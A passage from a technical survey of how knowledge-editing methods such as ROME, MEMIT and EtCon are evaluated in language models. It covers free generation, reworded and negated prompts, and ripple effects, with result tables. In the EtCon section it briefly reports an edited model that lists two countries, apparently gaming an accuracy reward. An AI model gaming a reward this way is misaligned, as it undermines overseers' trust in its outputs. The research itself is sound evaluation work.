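| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 80.3 | 88.2 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
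| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 21.2 |

GRACE and WISE lower the averages a lot. The four editors that change existing weights average about 56% on QAEdit, 64% on zsRE and 78% on CounterFact across all three models. These averages are still well below the conventional scores, but a single local update makes the model write the new answer more often than not. CounterFact's answers are mostly short, which probably raises its score.

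### Which choice inflates the scores most?

As in the Beijing airport example, a model can get credit under teacher forcing for an answer it would never write. This can happen even when the model gets the first token right. One QAEdit question is who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Suppose each word of the answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", is one token, and the edited model's first choice after "Wilhelm" is "Wien", the surname of a later laureate.

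| Step | Text so far, teacher forcing | First choice | Text so far, free generation | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Wilhelm | The question | Wilhelm |
| 2 | ... Wilhelm | Wien | ... Wilhelm | Wien |
| 3 | ... Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | ... Wilhelm Wien | A full stop |

With teacher forcing, the model gets two of the three answer tokens right, but in free generation it names the wrong physicist. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so even if the model had got all three tokens right, the score would not have reflected anything it would have written after them.

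To separate the effects of the four choices, Yang and colleagues changed each one individually for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged in a sequence that starts with conventional scoring and adds one change per row.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
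| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Cutting the answer to the target's length inflates the scores most for every editor except GRACE. Letting the model stop by itself lowers scores by 17 to 37 points, while dropping teacher forcing lowers them by 8 to 25. GRACE loses most of its score when "Please answer the question" precedes the question, presumably because its memory responds only to inputs very close to the stored one. The final scores differ from the main results (ROME has 55.6% here and 69.1% there), so the table is more reliable for the relative size of the steps than for their exact values.

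The effect of each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, dropping teacher forcing doesn't lower FT-M's score and lowers ROME's by only 1.8 points. But when the model then has to stop by itself, FT-M falls from 100.0% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%. So on the bare question, the edited model nearly always begins with the right answer but often adds text that makes it wrong.

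### How a flipped preference gets lost

A positive margin means only that the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a third answer can still come first, as "London" did in the Space Needle example. This has more chances to happen when the model writes freely. ROME's search raises the probability of the new answer directly after the prompt. If the model starts its reply with other words, such as "The first prize went to", it has to give the answer in a context that the search didn't cover.

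Edited models can also give the new answer and then keep writing. Yang and colleagues found that such models repeated the answer, added irrelevant text or contradicted themselves. One model wrote Röntgen's full name repeatedly. Another, asked about India's upper house, gave the intended answer, "Mary Kom", and went on to describe her career as an Olympic boxer. A model asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon gave the target answer, "April 1st", but then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

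This may be partly due to the editors' losses, which train the model to produce the answer but not to stop after it. The model may also be part of the cause. This is the base version of Llama-3-8B, which was trained only to continue text, and even an unedited base model often keeps writing after it answers. How much the extra text should count against an edit is debatable. A reader can still get the answer when Röntgen's name appears three times, but can't tell which date the April Fools' reply means.

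All of these tests used greedy decoding, so the new answer needed only a small lead to be written. Many applications instead sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones. After the strong edit in the Space Needle example, "Paris" had a probability of 0.62. Greedy decoding would always write it, but sampling from the full distribution would start the answer with a different token 38% of the time.

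Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that a model's confidence can rise less than its accuracy after an edit. They tested ten models with 3 to 8 billion weights and measured confidence in an answer as the product of its token probabilities. For Llama3.2-3B on reworded prompts, accuracy rose from 12.5% for the original answers before editing to 67.3% for the new answers after ROME edits. Average confidence rose from about 9% to 52%, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and its miscalibration score (average confidence minus accuracy).

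This model showed no such lag on the edited prompts themselves, where accuracy reached 97.5% and confidence about 92%. This is expected, since ROME's search aims for a probability of about 95% on its own prompts. The shift towards low confidence on rewordings appeared in most of the models, though not all. Hasegawa and colleagues point out that the risk grows with the length of the output, because every sampled token is another chance to go wrong. If a reply has 20 steps that each go right with a probability of 0.95, all 20 go right only 36% of the time.

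### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, so an edit has to hold through much more of the model's own writing. Ren and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its larger R1 model. They edited one zsRE fact at a time, let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, and used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge the answers. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 96% of 250 checked cases.

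On the reasoning model, ROME reached 36% reliability and AlphaEdit 43%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but doesn't reason at length by default, they reached 80% and 83% after a single edit. Each figure comes from about 100 questions, so the gap between ROME and AlphaEdit could be chance, but the drop from about 80% to about 40% is too large to be chance. MEND, however, did better on the reasoning model, with 36% against 18%.

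Ren and colleagues also tried a baseline called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which leaves the weights alone, looks up the new fact in a stored text and puts it in the prompt. It scored 85% on the same reasoning model. So the model can use a new fact throughout its reasoning, and the limit of 1,024 tokens can't be the main obstacle. SCR plausibly does better because the fact stays in the prompt while the model reasons. SCR isn't fully comparable to weight editing, though, because it needs a store of facts and a search for every question.

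The published transcripts include cases where the model mentions the new answer and then drops it. One edit was supposed to make Dagobert the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?" and then "Wait, no", described Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and settled on Clovis I as his father. Another edit was supposed to change the constellation of the star Tau Herculis to "Hornax". The model treated Hornax as the star's name and gave the constellation as Hercules, which is the true answer. A third edit was supposed to make Darius III the spouse of Atreus. The model first agreed, then tried to recall such a marriage and concluded that there was no record of one.

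Ren and colleagues describe such failures as a return to outdated knowledge. That fits Tau Herculis but not Eteocles, where the model answered Clovis, which was neither the original answer, Oedipus, nor the new one, Dagobert. The edit seems to have made the model place Eteocles in the wrong period of history, much as essence drift made a model treat Liberty Island as a university campus. The model may well have come to prefer Dagobert over Oedipus even though it gave neither answer.

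In every published transcript, the reasoning opens with the new answer or its first words, so a test of the next token would have counted these edits as successes. Ren and colleagues chose the transcripts to illustrate failures, so the transcripts don't show how often each kind of failure occurs. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may store knowledge in a more distributed way, but the transcripts point to a simpler cause: the model checks the new answer against other things it has learned and rejects it.

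### Training on the model's own replies

If edits fail because the editor never trains the model on text the model wrote itself, further training on such text might help. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes editing the model first and then training it on complete replies, a stage called consolidation.

The first stage fine-tunes the W_proj matrices in five layers. The training text is a chain of reasoning that the unedited model wrote for the question, with the new answer at the end. For each token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability before the edit. Training then maximises the average of

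min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)),

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.6, the gradient for a token vanishes once the token is 1.6 times as probable as before. This protects the rest of the model but limits the edit. A factor of 1.6 adds only 0.47 to a log-probability, whereas the Space Needle's gap was 4.9.

In the second stage, the model writes eight complete replies to each edited question. A program scores each reply, giving a weight of 0.7 to the correct final answer and the rest to clean output, consistency between reasoning and answer, and format. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each reply's reward with the average of its group:

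advantage of reply i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + ... + R₈)/8.

If two replies earn 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25. The two good replies get an advantage of 0.75 and become more probable, while the others get −0.25 and become less probable.

Li and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in a row to each model. Yang and colleagues saw average reliability fall to about 10% in this harder setting. Li and colleagues let the models generate freely, asked them to reason step by step, and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The table gives reliability.

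| Editor | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 61.0 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EtCon | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 59.6 | 75.1 |

EtCon scored highest in all six columns, mostly by a wide margin, although AlphaEdit came within about six points on CounterFact in Llama. Most of EtCon's gain comes from its second stage. On CounterFact in Llama, the first stage alone reached only 3.3%. The second stage also improved other editors. On zsRE in Llama, it raised FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%. It could not repair AlphaEdit in Qwen on QAEdit, where the edits had already destroyed the model's ability to answer.

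The second stage raised reliability only from 2.8% to 5.2% when applied to an unedited Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that the edit stores the fact and the second stage trains the model to use it. Another possible explanation is that the edit only makes the new answer common enough for the second stage to reinforce, and the model learns the fact mostly in that stage. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if at least one of the eight replies contains it. The chance of that is 1.6% if the model gives the new answer with a probability of 0.002, and 57% if the probability is 0.1.

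Rewarding only the final answer would not be enough. Llama's reliability on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 51.6% without the reward for consistency, and to 56.1% without the reward for clean output. One edit was meant to make the model say that the football manager Fernando Santos is a citizen of the United States. In one failed reply, the model concluded in its reasoning that he was a citizen of Portugal, wrote "United States of America" as its final answer, and then added a correction saying that he was Portuguese. In another, it listed both countries, which looks like a way to earn the accuracy reward while keeping the original answer.

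EtCon also reached 88.6% reliability on 1,000 zsRE facts in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and scored 53.5% on reworded questions. Its reliability is about twice what Ren and colleagues found for ROME and AlphaEdit, but they used a different model, and EtCon trains on free replies to the same questions used to measure reliability.

The second stage, consolidation, makes the procedure much slower. The first stage takes about six seconds per edit, similar to AlphaEdit and MEMIT, whereas 15 training steps of consolidation took about an hour, and the main configuration lists 100 steps on eight GPUs. Li and colleagues mention the five-layer restriction only when describing the first stage, so the second may change weights throughout the model. If it does, the whole procedure may no longer count as a local update.

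## Does the new answer hold when the question is put differently?

The edited prompt is the easiest test of an edit, because the editor optimised for it. People will word the question in other ways, and the position of the change matters because only the subject's name and the words before it affect the key.

### Renamed subjects and added text

Yan and colleagues, whose similarity measurements predicted trouble with renamed subjects, also tested how often edits still worked when the subject was renamed. They used 400 CounterFact facts that the unedited model knew, edited them one at a time and applied the top-answer test. These are the success rates for Llama-2-7B (R-ROME is ROME with its key-averaging bug fixed).

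| Editor | Edited prompt | Reworded question | Renamed subject | Shuffled subject | Long added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| R-ROME | 99.7 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 14.7 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |
| EMMET | 99.7 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 16.3 | 83.7 |

Results are worst for shuffled subjects, but these matter least in practice. Shuffling the tokens of "Slovenia" gives "ia Sloven", which isn't a name for anything, so failing to give the new answer there is arguably not an error. Failing on a renamed subject is a real error, because a user who asks about the Republic of Slovenia after an edit about Slovenia should get the new answer. With ROME, the model fails to give it about four times in ten.

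Rewording the question lowers ROME's score about as much as renaming the subject does, so changed keys probably don't explain all the failures. ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrases in GPT-J, compared with 63.8% here, probably in part because that older score used the easier preference test. The models and paraphrases also differ, so the comparison is rough.

The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, where ROME scored 71.1% and 63.2% on renamed subjects. ROME did worse on zsRE in all three models. In Llama-2-7B, it scored 92.1% on the edited question, 44.4% with a renamed subject and 68.2% with long added text.

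Translating a question changes both the subject's name and the words around it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measures how far ROME edits move the margin in Gemma3-4B when the edit and the question are in different languages. English edits to CounterFact facts raised the margin by an average of 2.58 in English, 0.64 in German, 0.25 in Hindi and about 0.03 in Chinese. The old answer's initial lead on the German prompt may differ from its lead in English, and a quarter of the English shift will flip the preference only if that German lead is small. German edits raised the English margin by 2.09, much more than English edits raised the German margin.

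### Correcting the key

Yan and colleagues' remedy, REP (Robust Edit Pathway), adds a small network that moves the keys of reworded prompts towards the edited key. It replaces a key k with

k̂ = k + gate(k) × proj(k),

where proj(k) is the correction and gate(k) switches it on or off for each token. They train the network for ten steps to increase the whitened similarity between the edited key and the keys of the subject's other names, shuffled forms and contexts. A second term in the loss keeps the edited key where it is. The training never uses the new answer.

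With ROME in Llama-2-7B, REP raised success on renamed subjects from 61.0% to 88.0%, and on shuffled subjects from 13.0% to 59.9%, but the network had seen those rewordings in training. On rewordings it had not seen, success rose from 62.6% to 75.5% for renamed subjects and from 13.7% to 28.7% for shuffled ones. Adding long text did little harm even without REP, and REP raised success on those prompts by less than two percentage points, whether or not the network had seen them in training.

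Locality, the share of related facts that stay intact, fell more in some models than in others. For ROME, it fell by only 1.5 points in Llama-2-7B, but from 95.6% to 91.0% in Qwen2-7B. For EMMET in Qwen2-7B, it fell from 92.5% to 76.4%. This trade-off is expected because a network that pulls more keys towards the edited one will sometimes pull in a key that belongs to another subject.

### Prompts that mention the original answer

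Added text is more of a problem when it contains the original answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer on the plain prompt but returns to the original one after such text. They tried three kinds of prefix:

- a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, up to three sentences long;
- the original answer repeated, such as "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by";
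- a question that states the original fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

The table shows how often edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the original answer on prompts built from CounterFact. On the plain prompts, all four editors passed the preference test every time.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
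| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the original answer on it. The rates in the table therefore come from hard cases and don't measure how often edits fail in general. They also show that when one editor fails on a prompt, others often fail on it too.

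*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduces a broader test set, CHED, which puts sentences about the subject, the original answer, the new answer or related things before the edited prompt. It concludes that even editors with good scores often fail when such context is present. When Park and colleagues ran CHED, however, sentences based on the original answer lowered scores only modestly. MEMIT scored 73.6% after these sentences and 77.8% after sentences based on the new answer. The corresponding scores were 88.6% and 94.2% for AlphaEdit, and 92.0% and 95.6% for SUIT.

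Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the prefix and swapped vectors between the two runs, much as in causal tracing, to find out how the original answer comes back. The new answer became less probable when they took the subject's vector in the early layers from the prefixed run, and the original answer came out ahead when they took the vector at the end of the prompt in the later layers. It seems that the prefix weakens the edit at the subject and attention in the later layers then brings in the original answer.

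They traced this second step to particular attention heads. To find these heads, they multiplied each head's output by the matrix that turns vectors into logits, and picked the heads that gave the original answer a probability above 10%. Switching these heads off in a ROME-edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the original answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The original answer was still more likely on average, so the heads are only part of the cause.

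Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads encode the original knowledge. But all three prefixes contain the original answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. A model can write "Google" after ten repetitions of "Google" without having stored anything about Tim Cook working there. Repeating an unrelated company's name would be a useful control.

They also split the heads' output matrices into separate directions and found that the most important ones pointed to the original answer far more often than to the new one. This evidence is limited because they had selected the directions for raising the original answer's probability. Their experiment on unlearning, where training makes a model refuse to give certain information, is more persuasive. An automatically optimised string of tokens brought the information back, and removing a tenth of the directions in the relevant heads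 cut the information's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. Simple copying is a less likely explanation here, though the experiment covered only 50 prompts and no factual edits.

### Negated prompts

Negating a prompt changes its correct answer. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, which they changed from French to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Many continuations would be acceptable, but not "English".

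The study covered nine editors, all relatives of ROME and MEMIT, on four datasets, with 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100. An answer counted only if every token matched the target. The study also included edits made from negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and tested them on plain and negated prompts. The table shows how often AlphaEdit made Llama-3-8B-Instruct produce the target. The third dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, contains counterfactual facts based on WikiData, and MQuAKE was built for multi-step questions.

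| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, and that edits probably work through shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. They think the edit links "Darrieux" to "English" and that the words in between have little effect.

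On Wiki-Counterfact, each of the nine editors produced the target on only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, compared with 65% to 78% of plain ones, which doesn't fit the claim of a general collapse. According to the paper's text, this dataset usually has the highest rate of such errors, but in the paper's table it has the lowest.

These low scores look less reassuring alongside the appendix, which repeats the experiment with the preference test. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model edited with AlphaEdit seldom wrote the new answer after "not", but it still ranked that answer above the original on 78.2% of negated prompts, even though the original would have been a correct continuation. On CounterFact, the preference scores were 99.4% on plain prompts and 94.6% on negated ones.

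A more serious problem is that neither the main tables nor the appendix shows how the unedited model handles negation. We would need to know how often it completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it does so about as often as the edited model completes it with "English", the edited fact behaves like any other fact in the model, and the error comes from how the model handles negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this, because it finds that models often misjudge negated text as containing false information. Installing negated facts with AlphaEdit helped only slightly.

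There is also a structural reason why these edits can't respond to "not". The word comes after the subject, so it doesn't change the key. Only the later layers, which the edit leaves unchanged, can take the negation into account. An edit of this kind will therefore probably handle negation no better than the unedited model does, and it may do worse if it promotes the new answer so strongly that the later layers can't suppress it.

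The results for edits made from negated statements are harder to excuse. On Wiki-Counterfact, the word "not" made a large difference when it appeared in the test prompt. Yet after edits stating that something was *not* the case, the model still gave the target on 36.2% of plain prompts. This can happen because the main loss in the search for a target value only measures whether the value makes "English" likely after the given words, so a value that makes "English" likely after almost any words also satisfies it.

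### Judging a statement true or false

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true. Each prompt gave a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked for a one-word reply, "True" or "False". Edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer on 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but answered "True" to only 37.3% of the corresponding statements. The drop was smaller in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 98.2% to 64.6% for MEMIT and from 95.6% to 76.5% for AlphaEdit.

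Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit. Suppose that, out of 100 statements, the model labels 20 true both times, changes 30 from false to true, and labels 50 false both times. It labels half the statements true after the edit, but its score is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. This rule has the advantage of counting only changed labels as successes. But a damaged model that labeled everything true after the edit would also score well, and the paper reports no control for that.

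The drop isn't universal either. AlphaEdit's scores on Wiki-Counterfact in Llama were almost equal, at 65.4% and 65.8%, and EMMET's score on MQuAKE in Qwen rose from 38.2% to 74.1%. But most of the differences are large. After many edits, a model writes "English", but a user who checks the fact with a yes-or-no question may well still get the original answer.

### Overfitting to the edited prompt

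Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for the shortcut account in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, where they do test the unedited model. They argue that editors overfit. An editor is given one fact, usually in one wording, and part of its loss falls as the new answer becomes more probable after that prompt. That part of the loss does not distinguish between learning that "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" and learning the cruder rule "write Steve Jobs whenever Microsoft comes up".

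If the model has learned the cruder rule from the edit, the new answer should also appear where it makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked other questions about the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded, and asked the edited question about other subjects, such as who founded Amazon. The table gives results for GPT-J. The paraphrase column uses the preference test, and LTI is a remedy they propose.

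| Editor | Probability of new answer, same subject | Correct answer beats new answer, same subject | Correct answer beats new answer, other subjects | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 6.8% | 79.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME with LTI | 10.2% | 28.4% | 81.9% | 96.3% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 17.7% | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| MEMIT with LTI | 20.0% | 29.9% | 82.8% | 91.0% |

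After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer an average probability of 54.2% on questions about the edited subject for which it made no sense as an answer. Answers to questions about other subjects hardly changed. Both results are expected, since ROME's key contains the subject but not the relation. Plain fine-tuning also overfits to the relation, and it reduced the score for other subjects from 84.3% to 9.7%. In Llama-2-7B, ROME's effect was weaker but still large, raising the new answer's probability from 0.7% to 21.8%.

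Edits made by ROME and similar methods can fairly be called "shortcuts" in one sense, because they tie the new answer to the subject much more than to the fact. Comparing them to adversarial attacks goes too far, since the edits also carry over to most paraphrases and make correct answers to multi-step questions more probable.

Zhang and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting:

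- A tight limit on each weight's change reduced overfitting in fine-tuning but left the paraphrase score at 45.4% in GPT-J. Loosening the limit improved paraphrases and brought the overfitting back.
- Editing many facts at once with MEMIT made little difference, probably because each fact still had only one example.
- Spreading a MEMIT edit over more layers generally helped, at a small cost in paraphrase scores.
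- Adding paraphrases to MEMIT's search improved results on paraphrases and worsened them on every other task. The edit had learned to produce the new answer whatever the wording.
- Adding other true facts about the subject to the search reduced overfitting on all the tasks, which makes sense because those facts show where the new answer doesn't belong.

Their own method, LTI (Learn the Inference), uses the fact that an unedited model can often reason sensibly from a statement in its prompt. They give the unedited model a prefix such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" and use its behaviour as the target for the edit. The search for the new value then minimises

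α × (−log p(new answer | prompt)) + β × (output difference) + λ × (subject difference).

The output difference is the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions on the plain prompt and the unedited model's predictions with the prefix. The subject difference compares the two models' vectors for the subject at a later layer. As the table shows, LTI lowers the new answer's probability on prompts where that answer is wrong, but the edited model still prefers the correct answer far less often than the unedited model does.

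Less overfitting doesn't guarantee better results on the tests of negation and truth. When Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT with LTI on CounterFact in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model produced the target on 66.9% of negated prompts, only slightly less often than after plain MEMIT (69.4%). It accepted 54.4% of the edited statements, compared with 64.6% after plain MEMIT.

Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, took a similar approach after comparing how models process edited and ordinary facts. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, one can compare it with facts the model learned before the edit, such as that the Thames flows through London. For the ordinary facts, the probability of "London" rose gradually from layer to layer. For the edited fact, it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. They read this as a sign of a shortcut, but the rise would also be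 steep if the editor had simply pushed the final probability much higher than usual.

STEAM adds a term to ROME's loss that pulls the edited fact's vectors in the middle layers towards the average for known facts with the same answer. It improved multi-step answers by two to six points across three models. Paraphrase scores barely changed, but they were already above 95% on the preference test, so they had little room to improve.

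These remedies all compute a small update from a handful of prompts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) compared such edits with training on many model-written documents that treat the new fact as true. It tested whether the fact carried over to related questions, whether it survived direct challenge, and whether the model represented it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. ROME-style edits failed to implant facts this deeply, but training on the documents often did. Even then, facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile.

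## Does the model draw the consequences of the new fact?

Changing one fact usually means that others have to change too. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Boris Johnson is the prime minister of the United Kingdom, and an edit replaces him with Rishi Sunak, as someone might have wanted in late 2022. The new fact has at least four kinds of consequence:

- Other names for the subject should lead to the same answer, so the prime minister of Britain is also Sunak.
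- The reverse relation should hold. If someone asks which country Sunak leads, the answer is the United Kingdom.
- Facts that depended on the old answer should change, so Johnson no longer leads a government.
- Two-step questions should get new answers. The prime minister's wife is now Akshata Murty instead of Carrie Johnson.

Other facts, such as the country's capital, should stay the same. ROME's loss covers none of these consequences, so whether they follow depends on how the model's unchanged weights use the edited layer's output.

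### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a test set, RippleEdits, to measure them. Its 4,000 edits are 2,000 recent additions to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions. The edited model passes a question if it writes the right answer within 20 tokens. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the edited prompt, and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

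The table shows average scores for GPT-2 XL on four of the six criteria, with questions adapted to the prime minister example.

| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country does Sunak lead? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| A further fact about the new answer | Who is married to the UK's prime minister? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Another subject that leads to the edited one | Who is prime minister of the country where Big Ben stands? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
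| Other facts about the subject | What is the capital of the UK? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two criteria are aliases and preservation. Preservation means that a newly added sibling, for example, shouldn't displace existing siblings. Alias scores were at least 86.8% in every setting, which inflates the overall averages. With MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the average for popular subjects was 49.6%, but aliases and preservation both scored 100%, while the other four criteria averaged only 24%.

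The alias scores seem to conflict with the 61% that Yan and colleagues found for renamed subjects after ROME edits. Differences in method may explain this. RippleEdits drops any alias the unedited model couldn't handle and accepts the new answer anywhere in the 20 tokens, whereas Yan and colleagues required it to be the top answer.

When an edit failed to carry over to a related fact, it usually still changed the model's answer, but not to the correct one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures of ROME in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

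The same model did much better when Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On random subjects, LLaMA averaged 82.5% this way, against 48.7% with ROME. The model can therefore draw many of these inferences when it reads the fact, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain most of ROME's failures.

RippleEdits scores each editor only on the edits that worked, so comparing editors can be misleading. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reran 100 edits about popular subjects on newer models. Between 18 and 99 of them passed the initial check, depending on the model and method. An editor that succeeds only on 18 easy facts could score higher than one that succeeds on 99 facts.

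### MQuAKE and two-step questions

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) focuses on questions that chain two to four facts. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing. The main set has 9,218 such cases, and a second set has 1,868 cases based on real changes between 2021 and 2023.

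Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J on 3,000 of the invented cases, restoring the weights after each one. The second column gives the share of cases in which the model recalled every fact in the chain. For the last column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Editor | Every single fact known | Chained question | Chained question with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
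| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT edits, the model could retrieve every fact it needed in 91.3% of cases but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. A score of 100% is not a fair standard, because the unedited model could retrieve every original fact and still answered only 40.5%. Some of those answers may have come straight from its training text, which could well mention WALL-E and Emeryville together, whereas no text links WALL-E with Beijing, the answer after the edit. Reasoning in writing raised ROME's score to about half of the unedited model's, presumably because the model could then retrieve one fact at a time.

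The scoring is generous, since a case counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of three wordings of the question. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore also reports accuracy per question. A model that gets only one wording right in every case scores 100% per case but 33% per question. Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-case subset in September 2024 because some of its facts conflicted. These conflicts matter most when researchers apply the edits from many cases together, since one case may change a fact that another relies on.

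The gap persists in newer models. In *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Guo, Sun and colleagues report that ROME scored 4.0% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.0% with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their own method stores the new facts outside the model, breaks each question into steps and checks every step against the store. It scored 53.1% and 38.9% with the same two models. They attribute ROME's scores partly to instability from many edits, so the figures may reflect accumulated damage as well as a failure to draw inferences.

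### Why an edit at one key misses the reverse question

A ROME edit changes the layer's output for other keys only in proportion to their whitened similarity to the edited key, which here is the key for "United Kingdom". The question "Which country does Rishi Sunak lead?" doesn't contain "United Kingdom". Its most important key is the one at "Sunak", and if that key's similarity to the edited key is near zero, the edit hardly changes the layer's output. The same is true of questions about Johnson.

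A higher similarity wouldn't help much either. The edit writes an output that makes "Rishi Sunak" likely, whereas the reverse question needs one that makes "the United Kingdom" likely. Gradients show both requirements at once. If two facts have gradients δ₁k₁ᵀ and δ₂k₂ᵀ at the same matrix, a small gradient step of size η on the first changes the loss on the second by about

−η (δ₁ᵀδ₂)(k₁ᵀk₂).

The step helps the second fact only if the two facts have similar keys and need similar outputs, or if the dot products of the keys and of the outputs are both negative. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) uses this kind of gradient similarity to predict which related facts an edit will reach.

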